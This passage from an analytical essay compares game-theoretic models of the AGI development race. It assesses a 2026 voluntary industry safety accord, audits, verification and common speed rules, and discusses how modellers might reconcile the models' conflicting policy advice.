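1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the company.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

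The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. They say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord contains no penalties, does not require them to publish audit results, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." "Police yourselves" is slightly unfair, since the third layer brings in outsiders, but a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. In Han's models, voluntary pledges work because breaking one carries a penalty. Without a penalty, at a risk of 50 per cent, two developers that had pledged to be safe would each still gain 25 by cheating.

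### More safety work and a faster race

Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race even if every company kept to it. The accord regulates safety, but the reward for speed drives the race. Han and colleagues' model cannot separate safety from speed, because skipping precautions is the only way to go faster. In Gan's model, by contrast, a laboratory can do more of both safety and capability research by serving fewer customers.

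To test the most that audits might achieve through extra safety work, Gan requires all three laboratories to devote a larger share of their compute to safety. The table shows the results for the scenario with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The third and fourth columns are calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Compute for safety | Compute the laboratories choose for capability research | Months to finish | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule on research |
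|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 17 | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 16 | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When laboratories do more safety research, another month of delay removes less hazard, so they have less reason to wait and they speed up. If the safety share rises to 25 per cent, they finish about two months earlier, which cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. As described earlier, they also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If audits made it 50 per cent more productive, the risk would fall to 59 per cent, whereas it would fall to 51 per cent if the laboratories kept to their old speed.

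The compensation is only partial, so the rule still makes AGI considerably safer. Gan compares it with the common rule, which reduces the risk to about 4 per cent but would delay AGI by several years, so the comparison makes the safety rule look weaker than it is. The best common rule that delays AGI by no more than a year leaves a risk of 47 per cent, even though it slows every laboratory. A 25 per cent safety share reduces the risk to 53.6 per cent with no delay.

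The table also suggests a compromise that Gan does not discuss. If laboratories had to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety and at most 50 per cent on capability research, the risk would be about 46 per cent and AGI would still arrive after 18 months. In this scenario, combining the safety rule with a limit that only stopped laboratories from accelerating would achieve about as much as a year's delay without the rule. Companies would find such a limit much easier to accept than a slowdown, though customers would get 25 per cent of the compute instead of 45.

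### What the accord's defenders can reply

In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A voluntary accord can start at once, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord already covers audits, board oversight and internal controls.

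Defenders could add that Gan's model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. The model's laboratories gain nothing from serving customers, so when 25 per cent of their compute goes to safety, they put the rest into capability research and shut down their commercial services. A real company needs income from customers to pay for its next data centre, so it would have less compute to move into research.

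The model also leaves out what auditors might learn. Han and colleagues' cutoffs show that a speed limit can do harm if the risk is low enough, and nobody has measured the risk well. Audits could improve the estimate before a government chose stricter rules. They could also catch individual dangerous systems before companies deployed them. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

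This is a good argument for audits, but a weaker one for delaying rules on speed. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent risk is enough to justify a rule if a disaster could do the public ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, and an audit is unlikely to show that the risk is lower. Audits would also inform policy better if governments saw the results.

The accord's defenders can point to Open Magazine's report that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Gan replies that this would make the four layers compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. That is true of the present text, but a law could require a company to pass an audit before training its next model. A company whose safety work fell behind would then have to wait, and extra spending on capability research would not help it get ahead. Such a law would need an agreed standard for passing and auditors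 who could refuse approval even when a company was losing its lead.

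## Comparing the models on common terms

In Gan's model, a law requiring companies to pass an audit before training their next AI system could make AGI safer, but the same law could do harm in Han and colleagues' model if the risk were low and fell only on the developers. The table lists the assumptions behind such disagreements for nine models.

| Model | Players | If nobody races | Who bears a catastrophe | Does slowing down alone lower the risk? | Can players respond to each other? | What players observe | Recommendation |
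|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Two developers or states | No AGI | Both | Not if the rival builds | No | Nothing before they choose | Pause together if the risk exceeds W/(W + C) |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | AGI arrives, with less risk | Both | Not if the rival accelerates | Only in the repeated version | The rival's past pace, in the repeated version | Verified cooperation if the danger outweighs the gain from speed |
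| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Superintelligence arrives safely | Both | Yes, because the state that pauses may win | No | The capability gap | A moratorium if C is high enough |
| Tan | Two states | Not considered; somebody deploys | Both | No | No; deployment ends the game | The value of AGI and its chance of being safe | Liability and prize-sharing |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Several teams | The most capable team wins safely | All teams | Yes, if that team wins | No | Nothing, their own capability or everyone's | Less hostility |
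| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Several firms | AGI arrives later, with less risk | All firms | Yes, if that firm wins | No | Nothing during the race | Fewer firms, and limits on resources in some markets |
| Gan | Several laboratories | AGI arrives later, with less risk | All laboratories | Yes, in part | No | Nothing during the race | A common limit on capability research |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Capability keeps pace with safety | Both | Yes, for the firm in front | Yes | Each other's progress, at once or after a lag | Transparency; firms may pace unaided if the hazard is high |
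| Han and colleagues | Many developers, in pairs | All take precautions and share the prize | Mainly the developer that causes it | Yes | By copying successful developers | Each other's earnings | Safety rules only at intermediate risk |

Eight of the nine models make catastrophe a shared loss, so that assumption explains little of their disagreement. More of it comes from different assumptions about what happens if nobody races and whether a player lowers the risk by slowing down alone.

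Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries decide before a race begins, when each can still choose to cooperate. Tan's players are already racing, and each takes the other's acceleration as given. On this account, both papers could be right because their advice applies to different stages, but neither model can be used to determine which stage we are in now.

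### How other fields compare rival models

Climate economists have faced a similar problem. In 2006 the Stern Review called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions, while a model by the economist William Nordhaus favoured a gradual start. When Nordhaus put the review's low discount rate into his model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. Much of the dispute was therefore about how to weigh future costs and benefits rather than about how the climate works.

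In 2010 a US government working group made a broader comparison, running three models of the damage from carbon dioxide with the same paths for population and economic growth and the same estimates of how strongly the climate responds. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, two models still produced estimates of nearly $30 a ton and the third about $6, largely because they made different assumptions about how warming harms the economy. Lowering the rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent raised their average from $5 to $35. The comparison showed which assumptions mattered, but it could not establish which damage estimate was right or how much future people should count. The group gave the models equal weight and published results for several discount rates.

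Epidemic forecasters have the advantage of soon finding out whether they were right. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of American deaths to a common hub, which compared them with the actual deaths. The hub's combined forecast was more consistently accurate than individual teams' forecasts, though errors were several times larger at long horizons.

Another pandemic exercise is closer to the kind of comparison needed for AGI race models. Katriona Shea and colleagues used 17 models to project how different ways of reopening workplaces would affect a mid-sized American county. The projected number of infections varied widely between models, but the models ranked the options in much the same order. The results could not determine how many infections were worth accepting for a shorter closure.

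There is no record of past AGI races to test race models against. Modellers can still compare the models by running them on the same inputs, swapping their assumptions, and checking whether they rank policies in the same order even when their numerical results differ.

### A procedure for race models

For AGI, the comparison could take five steps:

1. State the fallback outcome, meaning what happens if one player holds back and what happens if all do.
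2. Translate the payoffs into W, L, C and q.
3. Publish the cutoff at which the advice flips.
4. Change one assumption at a time until one model gives the other's advice.
5. Look for policies that help in most of the models.

The next table compares three models in which each player chooses once, with winning worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. In the LessWrong post, a player that races against one that holds back always wins. In the other two models, it wins 82 per cent of the time at every level of risk. That figure comes from Roussel and colleagues' main example, where it applies to equal states.

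| | The LessWrong post | Abraham and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back is better if the rival does too, at risks above | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| The same cutoff if losing costs 30 | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Holding back is better even if the rival races, at risks above | Never | Never | 26% |
| **At a risk of 20%:** | | | |
| Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | 44% | 28% | 13% |
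| Loss from holding back while the rival races | 8 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Risk of catastrophe if only one side races | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Abraham and colleagues' cutoff is only three percentage points from the post's, even though their title refers to a prisoner's dilemma and the post's title denies that there is one. The difference comes from how likely a lone racer is to win in each model. If a lone racer always won, the cutoff would be 10 per cent in all three models.

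The fallback outcome explains the second row. Fear of losing affects the cutoff only if AGI arrives even when both sides hold back, so raising the penalty for losing from 10 to 30 doubles the cutoffs in the last two columns and leaves the post's cutoff unchanged.

The third row depends on whether a model assumes that AGI is safe when the careful side wins. If Abraham and colleagues assumed this, their cutoff for holding back alone would also be 26 per cent. Roussel and colleagues' cutoff would disappear if they assumed that a single racer endangers everyone, no matter who wins.

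Some models are hard to express in these common terms. Nobody wins outright in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so it has no W or L, and its cutoffs are hazard rates. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose q themselves. One can still report each model's cutoffs in its own units and compare whether a policy raises or lowers them.

### Verification

At a risk of 20 per cent, inspections help in all three models in the table by giving each side the confidence it needs to hold back. At 5 per cent, inspections don't help in any of the three models, because each side would race even if it knew its rival was holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's model is similar in that transparency matters only between the two cutoffs.

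Tan is more doubtful, because verification would slow the race during development but could destabilize the last stage, when one side is close enough to break out and deploy. Tan thinks sharing the prize could reduce this danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that learn they are nearly level may cut their precautions, so what inspectors reveal also matters. Ideally, inspectors would report whether each side was keeping to the agreement without revealing how close it was to AGI, but that would be hard under a pacing agreement, which limits capability itself.

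### A common speed rule

At a risk of 20 per cent, a rule that made both sides hold back would raise each side's payoff from −18 to 0 in all three models. It would also help at 5 per cent, where verification alone fails, because it does not rely on each side wanting to comply.

The common rule still lowers the probability of catastrophe when Gan's inputs change substantially. If safety research is three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, the probability is 89 per cent in a race and 7.4 per cent under the rule. If it is twice as productive, the figures are 44 and 3.5 per cent. If the period of rapid progress lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the rule cuts the probability from 75 to 4 per cent. If a full-speed race carries a 25 per cent risk, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The benefit disappears if safety research produces no knowledge, because waiting then only adds danger.

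Other models limit the case for a rule. In a deadlock both sides would rather race, and in Han and colleagues' model a rule wastes effort when the risk is low and private. Bostrom's calculation also counts the people who would die waiting for AGI. Someone would also have to enforce the rule on every serious competitor. If it covered only American companies, it would be a common rule among them but unilateral restraint toward China.

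### Unilateral restraint

The models differ most on the effects of slowing down alone. At a risk of 20 per cent, a player that does this loses 8 in the LessWrong post but only 1.4 in Roussel and colleagues' model. Theirs is the only one of the three models in which slowing down alone makes anyone safer.

Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Under a milder limit of 10 per cent of compute, the share is still only 30 per cent. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do better because its rival may also slow down, and it can speed up again if the rival does not. Together, these results favour a slowdown that rivals can see and the laboratory can reverse.

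### A policy that helps in all three models

The comparison also shows the value of making defeat less damaging, as Frelinger and Mueller's resilience measures would. Suppose such measures reduced L from 10 to 0 on both sides. At a risk of 20 per cent, the confidence needed to hold back would fall from 44 to 29 per cent in the LessWrong post and from 28 to 13 per cent in Abraham and colleagues' model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each side would hold back even if it expected the other to race.

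### Estimates of catastrophe

The cutoffs of 7 to 10 per cent fall within the range of expert opinion. Gan cites medians of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, and Jones cites averages above 10 per cent for some questions. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. Gan also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 75 per cent for a period of rapid progress with almost no safety work.

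Most of these numbers, like the surveys that Roussel and colleagues used, cover AI as a whole rather than a race in particular. Gan expects the probability for a full-speed race to be higher than the overall figure, but nobody knows by how much. If the race probability were below about 11.8 per cent, Gan's model could not explain why laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. Taken at face value, the survey medians therefore lie outside the range that Gan's main calibration covers.

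Ordinary people are worried too, but polls are weak evidence about q. In a poll the LessWrong post cites, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They also report that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it.

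### How decisive winning would be

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give two examples of how quickly a lead in AI can disappear. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Competitors had seen that the approach worked, so they knew where to direct their efforts.

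Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. They think self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead in AI, but doubt it would improve fast enough. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, so imitation in 2024 may be a poor guide to the future. A rival's ability to copy a product in four months also doesn't show that a four-month military lead would be harmless.

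The incentive to race depends on how much more of AI's total value the winner would get than the loser, and on what the loser's security would be worth. Estimates of the total value don't measure either of these. Abraham and colleagues, for example, cite a range of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year for the world economy.

American officials have spoken as if the difference were enormous. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that, in military AI, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In the common notation, Vance treats L as very large, and Hegseth treats the expected loss from going slowly as greater than that from going fast. These statements may exaggerate what officials believe, but they are among the few direct signs of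 how a government weighs the payoffs.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

The leaders who endorsed Amodei's September call for a slowdown also had strong commercial reasons to keep going. Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the days after the call. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. That was a costlier signal than a statement of support, though a company can postpone a share sale without slowing its research.

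The White House accord relied on voluntary measures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had already noted the limited evidence on whether such measures work in the long term.

Continued racing would not show which game companies are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. A better test would be whether a company slowed down after outsiders confirmed that its rival had.

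Governments' concern about AI has not grown steadily. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on safety reporting as one sign that states increasingly fear a loss of control. Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office. The White House's 2025 AI plan then made global dominance its main goal, and the 2026 accord moved some way back toward caution.

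### People in AI race games

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is the most direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. As described earlier, players copied their opponents. A player's general taste for risk, tested separately, did not predict unsafe choices, but players who began with an unsafe move were more likely to make unsafe moves later.

Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted a simple evolutionary model to the results. In the best fit, players often behaved randomly, and payoffs only weakly affected which strategies spread. Most race models assume that players respond exactly to their incentives, so a sharp cutoff in theory may be a gradual change in practice. Governments have advisers and more time to think than volunteers in a short game, but their rivals also watch their first moves.

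### What can be measured

Before AGI exists, researchers could measure several of the inputs that decide the models' conclusions. They could record how much time a company saves by skipping safety tests and how long rivals take to match a new capability. Trial inspections could show how quickly outsiders notice a hidden training run. If a company slowed down, its competitors' spending and release dates would show whether they responded.

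The probability of catastrophe is a question of fact, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can test forecasters on smaller events, such as when a model will first evade a certain safeguard, and give more weight to the catastrophe estimates of those who do well. Success on smaller events would still be weak evidence about an event without precedent. The productivity of safety research is also hard to measure, because researchers can count the flaws they fix but can't tell how many catastrophes this prevents.

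W, L and C combine factual estimates, such as how much income or military power a winner would gain, with value judgments, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of national independence and how much weight to give future generations. Two governments with identical forecasts could therefore still disagree about whether to race. As with the discount rate in climate economics, the best a modeller can do is show how the advice changes under different value judgments.

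### States are not single actors

Critics object to treating a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, but reply that adding the "nested games" inside each state could make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but assume that governments guide what their companies do.

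The objection matters most when the people who decide would not bear the full loss. Suppose a president who expects to leave office soon counts only half the harm of a catastrophe. With W at 10 and C at 90, the cutoff in the LessWrong post rises from 10 to 18 per cent. A modeller can represent this by using the decision-maker's own payoffs, since using the nation's would make cooperation look easier than it is.

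### There may be no race

Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line. They see a lead as useful but temporary, and think governments should weigh it against safety as they would in any other industry. This objection is a serious problem for Tan's model, in which the game ends when somebody deploys AGI. It matters less for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms never win outright and may still race into danger.

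Moving first could also be a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues say this would change their game, and their formulas imply that if second place were worth more than first, each country would do better by holding back whatever its rival did. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, so that too few enter. The same model produces a race to the bottom when moving first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Knowing that firms or countries compete is therefore not enough to predict whether they will rush or delay.

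### Talk of a race may create one

Arbel and Tokson also argue that calling AI development a race can turn it into one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing too, which seems to confirm the original fear.

The stag hunt shows how this could happen. At a risk of 20 per cent, a player in the LessWrong post should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. A year of speeches about winning could lower that confidence from 50 to 40 per cent and start a race without changing any payoff. Such speeches would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

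Roussel and colleagues say that game theory only identifies which outcomes are stable and does not predict what the other player will do. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but readers may still take a title or headline as a prediction. A paper could do harm by calling the race inevitable if the game is really a stag hunt, or by calling cooperation easy if the game is not a stag hunt.

### Free parameters

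The last objection is that a modeller can get any answer by choosing the right numbers. Gan's strength of contest is clearly open to this objection, because it is fitted to an assumed research share.

Gan replies by reporting where the calibration breaks down. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. If it lasts nine months, a laboratory whose rivals chose that share would do better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it could. Roussel and colleagues publish the formulas for their cutoffs, and the LessWrong post has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates.

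These replies show how much depends on the numbers, but some conclusions hold whatever the numbers are. Changing L does not move the cutoff in the LessWrong post, and Tan's players do not wait if they think their systems are equally safe, whatever the value of C. Critics of such results have to challenge the model's structural assumptions, such as the one that a rival will deploy AGI regardless of what anyone else does.
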